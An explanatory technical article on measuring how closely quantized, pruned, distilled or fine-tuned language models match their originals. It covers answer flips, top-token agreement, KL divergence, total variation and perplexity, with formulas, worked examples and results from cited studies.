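# Top-token agreement, KL divergence and flip rates as measures of how similar two language models are

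## What does each metric measure?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. People often replace a model with a modified copy that needs less memory, runs faster or suits a particular task better. They then apply the original's test results to the copy, usually citing a single number as evidence that little has changed. Five such numbers are in use: accuracy on a benchmark, the number of benchmark questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, the share of text positions at which both models give the same token the highest probability, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities, and ratings of freely generated text. A copy can look nearly identical to the original on one of these measures and clearly different on another.

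Four procedures produce most copies. Quantization stores the model's weights (the numbers set in training) in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. Pruning removes weights or whole layers that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of the first (the teacher). Fine-tuning continues training on new data and, unlike the other three, is meant to change what the model does. Here, "the original" means the model that was tested, and "a derived model" means any model that these procedures produce from it.

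### The model in use is often not the model that was tested

Derived models are a large part of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download records of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models with public weights. It found that use of quantization had grown fivefold, and that a layer of intermediary organisations had emerged that quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models.

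Few of these conversions seem to be tested. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) examined the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found no record of a functional test on the library's pages or in the files. Patodiya then ran 305 of the files on programming problems. Seven solved at most 6 of 164, and all seven were low-bit versions of models with four billion parameters or fewer. Rebuilding five of the seven from the original weights produced identical tensors, so those five were useless even though the conversion procedure had been followed correctly.

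Customers who use a model over the internet know even less about what they are getting. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 produced a different distribution of outputs. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) examined 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The six that ran it in 8-bit precision scored on average 5.5 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark, and 9 points lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, than the thirteen that ran it in 16-bit. Customers seem less likely to get a different model than an altered version of the right one. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified models by their one-word answers to everyday questions, and found that 92 of 96 endpoints on the routing service OpenRouter served the model they advertised.

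According to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), people usually accept a quantized model when its task accuracy on benchmarks stays close to the original's.

### From logits to text

All the metrics start from the same place. For each token in its vocabulary (Llama 3 has 128,256) the model computes a raw score, the logit z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

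p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary.

The resulting probabilities, which add up to one, form the next-token distribution. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and one above 1 spreads it out.

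When two models assign different probabilities to the next token, some tokens appear at different rates under sampling, but greedy decoding gives a different token only if the models rank different tokens first. Gao and colleagues criticise audits that decode greedily because they check only each model's most likely token, while real users often sample.

There are also two ways to choose the text on which to compare the models. Under teacher forcing, both models score the same fixed text, so they have the same preceding words at every position. Under free generation, each model continues from its own earlier output, as it does in use. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of teacher forcing. The original model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, generated an answer using greedy decoding. A quantized version then received that answer as input, and the evaluation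 recorded every position where it would have chosen a different token. On a database query of 446 tokens, there were 5 such positions, an agreement of 98.9%.

Those five differences stay separate only because the procedure restores the original model's token after each one. If the quantized model had run freely, its output would have diverged from the original's text at the first difference, and the two models would have been predicting from different text after that. A teacher-forced score does not measure whether the quantized model's own continuation would have been an equally good query or a broken one.

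### Capability metrics

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) divides the measures into two groups. A capability metric measures how good one model is, so comparing two models means subtracting one score from the other. A distance metric measures how far one model is from another.

Accuracy is the simplest capability metric. For N questions, let aᵢ be 1 if the original answers question i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let bᵢ be the same for the derived model. Then

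accuracy of the original = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ, and accuracy of the derived model = (1/N) Σᵢ bᵢ.

How a model's answer is determined depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, evaluators usually look at a single token, the letter A, B, C or D. On other multiple-choice benchmarks, they usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full wording of each option.

Perplexity needs no questions, only a text. If xₜ is the token that actually stands at position t, and T is the number of positions,

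perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(xₜ) ).

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to an even choice among six tokens, and lower is better. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for llama.cpp, the open-source engine underneath Ollama, warns that values are not directly comparable across models, especially models with different tokenizers. It also warns that fine-tuned models typically score worse even though people rate their output higher. Perplexity is therefore well suited to comparing an original model with its quantized copy, which is what the llama.cpp contributors mainly use it for.

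The remaining capability metric is judged free generation, in which both models answer the same open-ended prompts and a person or another language model rates the answers. Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. Judged free generation is the only one of the five measures that evaluates whole answers as a user would receive them. It is also the most loosely defined, because the result depends on the judge, the prompts and the decoding settings, and no formula specifies any of these.

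### Distance metrics

An answer flip is a benchmark question on which exactly one of the two models is right. It is a gain if the derived model is the right one and a loss if the original is. In the notation above,

gains = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ

losses = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ (1 − bᵢ)

answer flips = gains + losses

change in accuracy = gains − losses.

The last two lines use the same two quantities, added in one and subtracted in the other, so accuracy can stay level while many answers change. Dutta and colleagues found that this often happens in compressed models.

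The flip rate leaves out questions that both models get wrong in different ways. Dutta and colleagues give two reasons for this. Two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong free-text answer, so including these changes would inflate the count needlessly, and users may not care about them on multiple-choice questions. Including them on multiple-choice tests would have raised the flip counts by another 20 to 40%. Not everyone has followed this convention. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026), on automated program repair, describes an earlier scheme for compressed image classifiers that has a category for changes from one wrong class to another, alongside degradations and improvements.

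Counting answer flips requires an answer key, but the other distance metrics work on any text because they compare the two models' next-token distributions directly. Here pₜ is the original model's distribution at position t and qₜ is the derived model's, both under teacher forcing.

Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token:

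agreement = (1/T) Σₜ 1[ argmax pₜ = argmax qₜ ],

where the bracket contributes 1 if the two top tokens coincide and 0 otherwise. The token flip rate is one minus this. llama.cpp prints the agreement under the label "Same top p".

Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the distributions, averaged over positions:

TV = (1/T) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ | pₜ(v) − qₜ(v) |.

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) points out that, under sampling, the chance that the main model accepts a draft token is exactly one minus the total variation between the two models' distributions.

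KL divergence is the average, under the original's probabilities, of the log ratio between the two models' probabilities:

KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln[ pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ].

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It would be infinite if the derived model gave zero probability to a token that the original might output.

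KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Forward KL, which puts the original first, heavily penalizes tokens to which the original gives substantial probability and the derived model gives almost none. Reverse KL, which puts the derived model first, heavily penalizes tokens that the derived model favours and the original almost rules out. *TempQuant* (2026) adjusts the temperature of a quantized model to bring it closer to its original. For the same quantized model, minimising forward KL led to temperatures between 1.09 and 1.22, while minimising reverse KL led to temperatures between 0.15 and 0.20. The difference arises mainly at positions where the top token has changed, because a lower temperature there puts more probability on the wrong token, which raises forward KL and lowers reverse KL. Token Arena uses a symmetrized version of KL, so KL figures from different sources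 may not measure the same quantity.

They also do not always average over the same positions. Felicio uses every position of a text, most often one that the original model wrote. llama.cpp's contributors by convention use the test portion of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Dutta and colleagues average over the tokens of the answer options in a multiple-choice benchmark, including the wrong options. Felicio also tracks only the original's 64 most probable tokens and groups the rest together, but this makes little difference, since the full calculation gives results a median of 0.3% higher.

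### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the two models meet at two positions.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Derived model | 0.40, 0.42, 0.18 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| Total variation | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Same top token? | no | yes |

At position A, the three terms of the KL sum are 0.50 ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.112, 0.30 ln(0.30/0.42) = −0.101 and 0.20 ln(0.20/0.18) = 0.021, which add up to 0.032. Total variation is half of 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.02, or 0.12. The KL divergence at position B, calculated the same way, is more than twice as large.

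Yet the top token changes at A and not at B, because the original model has a much smaller margin at A. The margin is the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. At A it is 0.20, so a modest shift is enough to put the second token in front. At B it is 0.84, so the top token can lose 0.15 in probability and remain far ahead. Greedy decoding therefore gives a different output only at A, even though the divergence is larger at B. With sampling, the output changes more at B, where the two less likely tokens together go from 10% of draws to 25%.

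Averaged over both positions, KL is 0.052 nats, total variation is 0.135 and top-token agreement is 50%. A reader can't tell from these averages at which position the top token changed.

Unlike the distances, perplexity depends on which token the text contains. If the text has the first token at both positions, perplexity rises from 1.49 for the original to 1.83 for the derived model, and the derived model looks worse. If the text has the second token at A and the first at B, perplexity falls from 1.92 to 1.78, and the derived model looks better. KL, total variation and agreement are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether a change was for the better.

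### Reading a distance against a capability

Dutta and colleagues argue that distance from the original model is a better criterion for compressed models than average score. Compression is meant to produce a substitute that uses fewer resources, and a substitute that answers differently from the original has failed even if its average score holds up. This argument is persuasive for quantization and pruning. It is less persuasive for fine-tuning, where a distance of zero would mean the training had no effect.

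The distance between two models also partly reflects their capability. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of three independently trained classifiers with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle one agrees more with the strongest because it is right more often than the weakest, even though it is not a copy. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distil a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and measure its agreement with the first teacher. Only agreement beyond that level is evidence of copying. The same caution presumably applies to next tokens, since any competent model would predict many of them.

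llama.cpp's figures for quantized versions of Llama 3 8B, measured on Wikitext-2 against the 16-bit original (perplexity about 6.23), give an idea of ordinary values:

| Version (nominal bits) | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | KL (nats) | Top-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q8_0 (8) | 7.96 | 6.23 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| q6_K (6) | 6.14 | 6.25 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| q4_K_M (4) | 4.58 | 6.41 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
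| q2_K (2) | 2.96 | 9.75 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

At 8 bits, perplexity rises by a negligible 0.04%, but the top token differs at 2.3% of positions. The number of changed tokens to expect from a given KL divergence depends on the model and the text.

### "Flip", "churn" and "loyalty"

The literature uses the word "flip" for two different events. Dutta and colleagues use it for a question whose answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Felicio and *Precision on Demand* (2026) use it for a position where the top token changed. The terms "answer flip" and "token flip" distinguish the two events, neither of which implies the other. If a model moves from option C to option D on an exam question and both are wrong, the top token has flipped but the correctness has not. A worked solution to an arithmetic problem may run to 300 tokens, which gives 300 opportunities for a token flip but only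 one for an answer flip, and a derived model may word several steps differently and still reach the same result. A "flip rate of 5%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of flip it counts.

Both ideas are older than large language models. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) discusses classifiers that a company repeatedly retrains and replaces. It defines prediction churn as the expected share of inputs on which the old and new versions give different predictions, and splits the differences into wins and losses. In its example, a classifier with 91% accuracy replaces one with 90%. Churn is 1% if the new version keeps every correct answer and adds some, and 19% if the two versions make entirely separate mistakes. Measuring churn takes no labels, but showing that the new version is better requires labelling about ten of the differing inputs in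 the first case and almost a thousand in the second.

The same count has since acquired other names. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) traces it to a 2004 paper that called it disagreement, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) adds "jitter" and "Hamming prediction differences". Top-token agreement is one minus churn, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes. The survey groups such counts under hard predictions, where only the winning class matters, and divergences under soft predictions, where the probabilities also matter.

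In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) applied both kinds of metric to compressed versions of BERT, an early language model used to classify text. Label loyalty is the share of inputs on which the compressed model predicts the same label as the original, whether or not that label is correct. Probability loyalty is 1 − √JS, where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the KL divergences from each model's distribution to the midpoint between them. Unlike KL, JS is symmetric and always finite.

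On a task with three labels, an 8-bit version of BERT and a distilled version with half the layers had almost the same label loyalty, 89.6 and 89.2, which means that about one prediction in ten had changed in each. The 8-bit model's probabilities had moved much further from the original's, so its probability loyalty was only 80.8, compared with 89.5 for the distilled model. The distilled model had an advantage on probability loyalty because its training had minimised the KL divergence from the original.

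## Why can accuracy stay level while many answers change?

Dutta and colleagues argue against relying on accuracy alone. They compressed five chat models and compared each copy with its 16-bit original question by question. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Yi with 6 and 34 billion. The six quantization schemes were the bitsandbytes library at 8 and 4 bits, GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits and SmoothQuant at 8 bits. The seven main tasks were MMLU, two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), three tests of common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande) and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage.

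Accuracy stayed within one point of the original's in most combinations and within two in nearly all, but answer flips were much more common. On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter Llama lost only 0.14 points under 4-bit GPTQ, but 6.5% of its answers flipped. On Winogrande, 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes left the largest Llama's accuracy unchanged, but 5.8% of its answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ kept flips below 1.5% on every task.

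The smallest Llama under SmoothQuant had the highest flip rate, 13.6% on MMLU, but its accuracy also fell by 2.4 points. About 8.0% of its answers changed from right to wrong, and 5.6% changed from wrong to right.

Pruning produced the same pattern. Earlier work had shown that removing the last few layers of a model barely affects its benchmark scores. Dutta and colleagues repeated this with the 13-billion-parameter Llama and found that flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed. As they deleted more individual weights with a method called Wanda, accuracy hardly changed but flips rose steadily. SliceGPT, which deletes whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, caused many flips even when it deleted very little.

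Dutta and colleagues also ranked their quantized models by KL divergence and by flips on MMLU. The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.981 (1 would mean an identical order). This is good evidence that the two distances agree when both come from the same questions, though it is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the models ranged from nearly unchanged 8-bit copies to rough 4-bit ones, and almost any distance would rise over that range. A rank correlation also can't be used to convert one measure into the other.

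### Why gains nearly match losses

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the original model answers 600 of them correctly. The derived model loses 30 of those and gains 27 others:

| | Derived model right | Derived model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 570 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 27 | 373 |

Accuracy goes from 60.0% to 59.7%, while 57 questions, or 5.7%, flip.

It makes sense that compression would turn some right answers into wrong ones, but it is harder to see why it would correct almost as many. Losing 30 of 600 right answers is a change rate of 5%. At the same rate, 20 of the 400 wrong answers would change. With four options per question, if each new answer were picked at random from the other three, about 7 of the 20 would be right. Accuracy would then fall by 2.3 points instead of 0.3.

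Accuracy can stay level partly because wrong answers change more often than right ones. A model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so their margins are smaller. If 13.5% of 400 wrong answers change, that is 54 changes. If the new answers were spread randomly over the three other options, about 18 of them would be right.

When a model ranks a wrong option narrowly first, the right option is often second, and the second-ranked option is the most likely to replace the first. If half of the 54 wrong answers that change become right, those 27 gains nearly cancel the 30 losses.

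These invented rates are close to measured rates. The table shows MMLU results for models quantized to 4 bits with bitsandbytes. The margins and rates of change come from Dutta and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from their flip counts, including and excluding changes from one wrong answer to another.

| Model | Mean margin when right / wrong | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Changed wrong answers that became right | Losses / gains (% of all questions) |
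|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 / 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 43% | 6.1 / 4.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.720 / 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% | 43% | 4.7 / 3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 / 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% | 50% | 3.2 / 2.4 |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 / 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% | 50% | 6.5 / 4.4 |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 / 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% | 60% | 4.5 / 2.9 |

Losses and gains balance only approximately, since nothing forces them to be equal. In every row, losses exceed gains by a third to a half, and accuracy falls by 0.8 to 2.1 points. The gap is wider when compression harms a model more. Llama 3 8B, quantized in the same way, went from right to wrong on about 10.9% of the MMLU questions and from wrong to right on 6.4%, so its accuracy dropped by 4.5 points. Gains are easier on tests with only two options, such as PIQA and Winogrande, because every changed wrong answer becomes a right one.

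In the 1,000-question example, the other 27 changed wrong answers move to a different wrong option, and the flip rate doesn't count them. Including them brings the total to 84 changed answers, or 8.4%. In Dutta and colleagues' data, including such changes raises the MMLU count by 43% and the maximum from 13.6% to 20.9%. These changes matter if the model is sorting customer requests, for example, because a misrouted request now goes to a different wrong department.

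### Compression as noise

If this explanation is right, answers can flip without any real change in the information stored in the model, and random changes to its weights should cause flips too. Dutta and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B. On ARC Challenge, accuracy went from 53.2% to 53.5%, and 6.05% of the questions flipped. Noise contains no information about science questions, so the gains can't have come from learning.

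Different schemes also tend to change the answers to the same questions. For the largest Llama on MMLU, 84% of the answers stayed the same under all six schemes, and the mean margin on those questions was 0.73. The mean margin was 0.23 for answers that changed under one scheme and 0.10 for those that changed under three.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned this idea into a formula. They studied reward models, which score answers so that a system can pick the better one. If compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the chance that the preference reverses is

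P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a margin of zero the chance is 50%, at one σ it is 16% and at two σ it is 2.3%. In their 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit scheme, between 89% and 100% of flips occurred at margins below two σ. The formula is less reliable for the total number of flips. It gave too high a total in all 30 combinations, and too low a total in two of six tests on ordinary chat models acting as judges.

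The formula also helps explain why larger models flip less. Under one 4-bit scheme, 24.9% of comparisons had margins below two σ for a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 7.0% for one with 8 billion. On RewardBench, a standard test of 2,985 such comparisons, the flip rate fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

One of these models, with a billion parameters, went from right to wrong on 60 RewardBench comparisons and from wrong to right on 59, so its accuracy changed by 0.03 points while 4% of its decisions reversed. That was the most even split among the 24 combinations that Shewale and colleagues list for this benchmark. Under the same scheme, the smallest model went from right to wrong on 133 comparisons and from wrong to right on 71. Wrong decisions were again more likely to reverse than right ones, 1.5 to 3 times as likely even among comparisons with small margins.

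Researchers disagree somewhat about what compression does to margins. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama found that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly, and used the shrinkage to predict the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of one percentage point. Shrinkage alone can't flip an answer, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never reverses its sign. To contribute to flips, it would have to make margins small enough for some noise or shift to reverse them. Shewale and colleagues also saw margins shrink, but adding shrinkage to their model improved its predictions on new comparisons in only 17 of 30 combinations.

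The same pattern appears in a more recent model. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 public questions. A version quantized to 4 bits gave a different answer to 1,000 of them. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another, so the 4-bit version got only six fewer questions right. Most of the changes (89%) were on the 17.7% of questions where the original model's confidence in its answer was below 70%. Quantization did not cause all 1,000 changes, because the two versions also ran on different software, and switching software without quantizing changed 156 answers.

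Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in social bias scores. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied 50 quantized models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* and found that up to 21% of responses moved between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Some developers of compression methods now report losses (correct answers that become wrong) separately from gains. *HiFA4* (2026), which describes a way of running a model's attention layers in 4 bits, reports the number of these "hurts" on the grounds that gains are often accidental, whereas a loss shows that a reliable capability has gone. The evidence on margins supports the claim about gains better than the claim about losses. Lost answers also come mostly from questions on which the original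 model preferred the correct answer only slightly, so many of them were never reliable.

### Perplexity cancels too, but less completely

If compression raises the log probabilities of some tokens in a text and lowers others by similar amounts, their average hardly moves, and neither does perplexity. Let εₜ be the change in the log probability of the token at position t. Then

ln(derived model's perplexity) − ln(original's perplexity) = −(1/T) Σₜ εₜ.

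Dutta and colleagues plotted these changes for four quantized versions of Llama 2 13B on Wikitext-2 and found them spread fairly evenly around zero. They then added random noise to the log probabilities of the chat version. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 left perplexity at 5.70, but the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, and KL divergence reached 5.67 nats. They concede that such noise may not accurately represent compression.

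The experiment probably exaggerates how much perplexity can hide. A constant 5.70 presumably means that the noisy probabilities no longer added up to one. In a real model they must, so whatever one token gains, others lose. This limits the cancellation. On text sampled from the original model itself, the expected average of εₜ is exactly minus the KL divergence, so the logarithm of perplexity rises by the KL divergence. Wikipedia articles are not samples from the model, but the figures that Dutta and colleagues give for Llama 2 13B come close to this rule:

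| Version | Perplexity (original 4.57) | Rise in log perplexity | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 4.57 | 0.000 | 0.00008 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 4.61 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 4.68 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 4.72 | 0.032 | 0.03 |

The llama.cpp figures for Llama 3 8B show the same pattern. At 2 bits, log perplexity rises by 0.448 and KL divergence is 0.445 nats.

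Perplexity therefore reflects compression, but it makes the changes look small. When the changes are slight, KL divergence is about half the variance of the log ratio between the two models' probabilities. A KL divergence of 0.03 nats then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.24, so token probabilities commonly rise or fall by a fifth or more, while perplexity rises by 3%. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity for this reason.

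### Overlap in correct answers from 8 bits to 2

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, approach the problem through the answers that survive. Their metric, correctness agreement, is the share of questions that both models answer correctly. In the 1,000-question example it is 57.0%. If both models have the same accuracy α, correctness agreement can lie anywhere between

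max(0, 2α − 1) and α.

Two models that each score 60% may therefore share all of their right answers, or as few as a third of them (20% of the questions). The flip rate follows from the same numbers:

answer flips = original's accuracy + derived model's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement.

For the example, this gives 60.0 + 59.7 − 114.0 = 5.7%.

Rababah and colleagues applied the metric to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each in eight llama.cpp formats from 8 bits down to 2, on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. These are some of their ARC results for Llama 3.2 3B, with the flip rate worked out from the formula:

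| Version | Accuracy | Both right | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | – | – |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 62.8% | 57.3% | 22.3% |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 62.1% | 56.9% | 22.4% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K) | 62.0% | 57.3% | 21.5% |
| 3-bit (Q3_K) | 60.4% | 55.2% | 24.1% |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 54.2% | 50.2% | 27.9% |

Nearly all of the difference appears between the original and the 8-bit version, with almost no further change until 3 bits. Quantization is unlikely to cause that pattern. In the llama.cpp figures, 8-bit quantization left the perplexity of Llama 3 8B almost unchanged, while Rababah and colleagues report a rise from 6.45 to 8.12 for Llama 3.1 8B. More likely, they tested the originals with a different setup from the quantized versions. The comparison among the quantized formats is more trustworthy, and it shows little change down to 4 bits and a clear decline at 2.

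The paper also overstates its main figure. It takes the highest correctness agreement, 68.2% for a 6-bit version of Mistral 7B on ARC, to mean that 31.8% of decisions flipped. But that 31.8% includes every question both models got wrong, so even a perfect copy can't have a correctness agreement higher than the original's accuracy. The two models' accuracies were 80.8% and 71.0%, for which the formula gives a flip rate of 15.4%.

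A clear example is Vicuna 7B on Winogrande, where the original and its 6-bit quantized version both score 52%, but only 29.4% of the questions are answered correctly by both. About 45% of the answers therefore flip between right and wrong. Winogrande has two options per question, so 52% is barely better than guessing, and two models guessing independently would disagree on half of the questions. The example shows that models with equal accuracy can still give many different answers, but not how much quantization changes a model that can do the task.

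### When accuracy is enough

If a company uses a model to answer exam questions and the copy gets just as many right, the company loses nothing by switching, because the newly correct answers make up for the newly wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be sufficient if the intended use is very similar to the benchmark, and that flips are only a warning, which may or may not turn into visible harm. They look beyond accuracy because people mostly use these models to write text, where they found flips to be a better guide to quality than accuracy.

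Shewale and colleagues put this reply more strongly: "Churn is instability, not damage." When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, switching from one to the other does not lower accuracy on average. The evidence on margins supports them, since most flips are of this kind.

The reply works for averages over many interchangeable questions, but less well when particular answers matter. Blagojevich and Sunderland point out that for a business using a decision model, each changed answer is a changed decision about some customer or document, regardless of overall accuracy. A team that has checked its 50 most important cases by hand can't assume from the copy's unchanged accuracy that it still gets them right. The margins do help here, because the team can recheck the cases where the original model's answer was barely ahead.

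How much a flip matters also depends on how the model's output is used. Shewale and colleagues tested the original and 4-bit versions of the reward model with 60 losses and 59 gains by having each pick the best of 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Excluding ties for first place, the two versions picked different solutions on 34.5% of the problems. The final answer differed on only 4.5%, because most of the differing solutions reached the same answer. A user who needs only the final answer would therefore rarely notice a switch to the 4-bit version, but one who reads the working would often see a different solution.

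## How many changed token choices does a given KL divergence imply?

A KL divergence of 0.03 nats can mean that 2% of a model's top tokens changed or that 10% did, depending on the model and the text. That is about the divergence llama.cpp's contributors measured for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B. For one model on one text, the relation is much tighter, and the token flip rate grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

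Most of the evidence comes from Felicio, who compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models (1 to 72 billion parameters) with their originals. Felicio tested nine kinds of alteration: three ways of quantizing the weights (plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ), quantizing the KV cache (the intermediate results stored for earlier tokens), three ways of deleting individual weights (SparseGPT, Wanda and deleting those smallest in magnitude), removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights.

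The original model generated the text in four of the five corpora by greedy decoding: solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; answers to MMLU questions; a mixture of GSM8K with MMLU questions in Portuguese; and continuations of Wikipedia excerpts. The fifth corpus was the real Wikipedia text. All scoring used teacher forcing. The study did not test every model on every corpus, and it covers 54 combinations of the two.

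### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

Suppose compression shifts every logit at a position by a small random amount of typical size ε. The margin, measured here as the gap in log probability between the two most likely tokens, equals the gap between their logits, so it also changes by an amount proportional to ε.

KL divergence grows differently. It rises from zero in whichever direction the logits move, so its curve is flat at the bottom and grows there with ε². The half-variance rule for slight changes, written for logits, is

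KL at a position ≈ ½ Var(Δz),

where Δz is the shift in each token's logit and the variance uses the original's token probabilities as weights. Doubling all the shifts doubles the change in the margin and quadruples the KL divergence.

The number of flips depends on the margin. Let ρ be the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of positions per nat of margin. If the margins move towards zero by d, every position with a margin smaller than d flips, which is a share ρd of all positions. Shifts in the other direction widen the margin and flip nothing. If the two directions are equally common,

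token flip rate ≈ ½ ρ E|Δg|,

where E|Δg| is the average size of the change in the margin. Take a density of 0.1 per nat, close to Felicio's estimate for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Changes averaging 0.4 nats would then flip 2% of the tokens, and changes averaging 0.8 nats would flip 4% at four times the KL divergence. Since E|Δg| is proportional to the square root of KL,

token flip rate ≈ κ √KL.

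Felicio calls κ the conversion factor.

The assumption about direction seems to hold. At positions with small margins, a median of 50.4% of the changes made the margin smaller. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested the same assumption on LLaDA and Dream, language models that fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Where the margin was below 0.1, 4-bit quantization changed 47% of LLaDA's choices and 51% of Dream's, about what a coin toss would give.

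The square root is an approximation. Felicio fitted the exponent of KL separately for each combination of model and corpus. The exponent averaged 0.478 on real Wikipedia text and 0.529 on GSM8K, and it differed reliably from the square root's 0.5 in 30 of 52 combinations. Larger margins are rarer, which lowers the exponent, but a third token sometimes overtakes the top token, which raises it.

The relation holds well for KL divergences from 0.001 to about 0.25 nats, but above 1 nat there are about 1.2 times as many flips as the same factor would predict. In Felicio's tests with 2-bit weights, KL reached 8 to 18 nats and 94% to 100% of the top tokens changed, so the flip rate could hardly rise further.

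Within that range, the kind of compression made little difference to the flip rate. For a given model, text and KL divergence, eight of the nine kinds of alteration produced flip rates within 2.4% of the rate predicted from the other kinds. The ninth, removing whole layers, caused 5.5% fewer flips than predicted. Compression evidently disturbs the margins much as random noise does.

The llama.cpp figures for Llama 3 8B fit this pattern, although they come from different software. From the 6-bit to the 4-bit version, KL divergence rises by a factor of 5.6, whose square root is 2.4, while the token flip rate doubles from 4.0% to 8.1%.

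### What a reduction in KL is worth

The number of token flips grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so a compression method that halves the KL removes only about 29% of the flips. Halving the flips requires cutting the KL to a quarter of its original value.

Felicio found a real case of this in quantization-aware training, in which developers keep training a model while simulating the rounding, so that the weights adapt to it. Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters have versions trained this way for one of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats. Compared with simply rounding the ordinary models to the same format, the training reduced KL divergence to between 0.29 and 0.57 times its value, but token flips only to between 0.55 and 0.77 times theirs. This almost exactly matches the square-root rule, which predicts between 0.54 and 0.75 times as many flips. A developer could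 therefore truthfully advertise a cut of up to 71% in divergence for a rounded model that still makes more than half as many different token choices as before.

By the same arithmetic, cutting KL divergence a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001 nats, reduces flips only tenfold, so very small divergences are less reassuring than they look.

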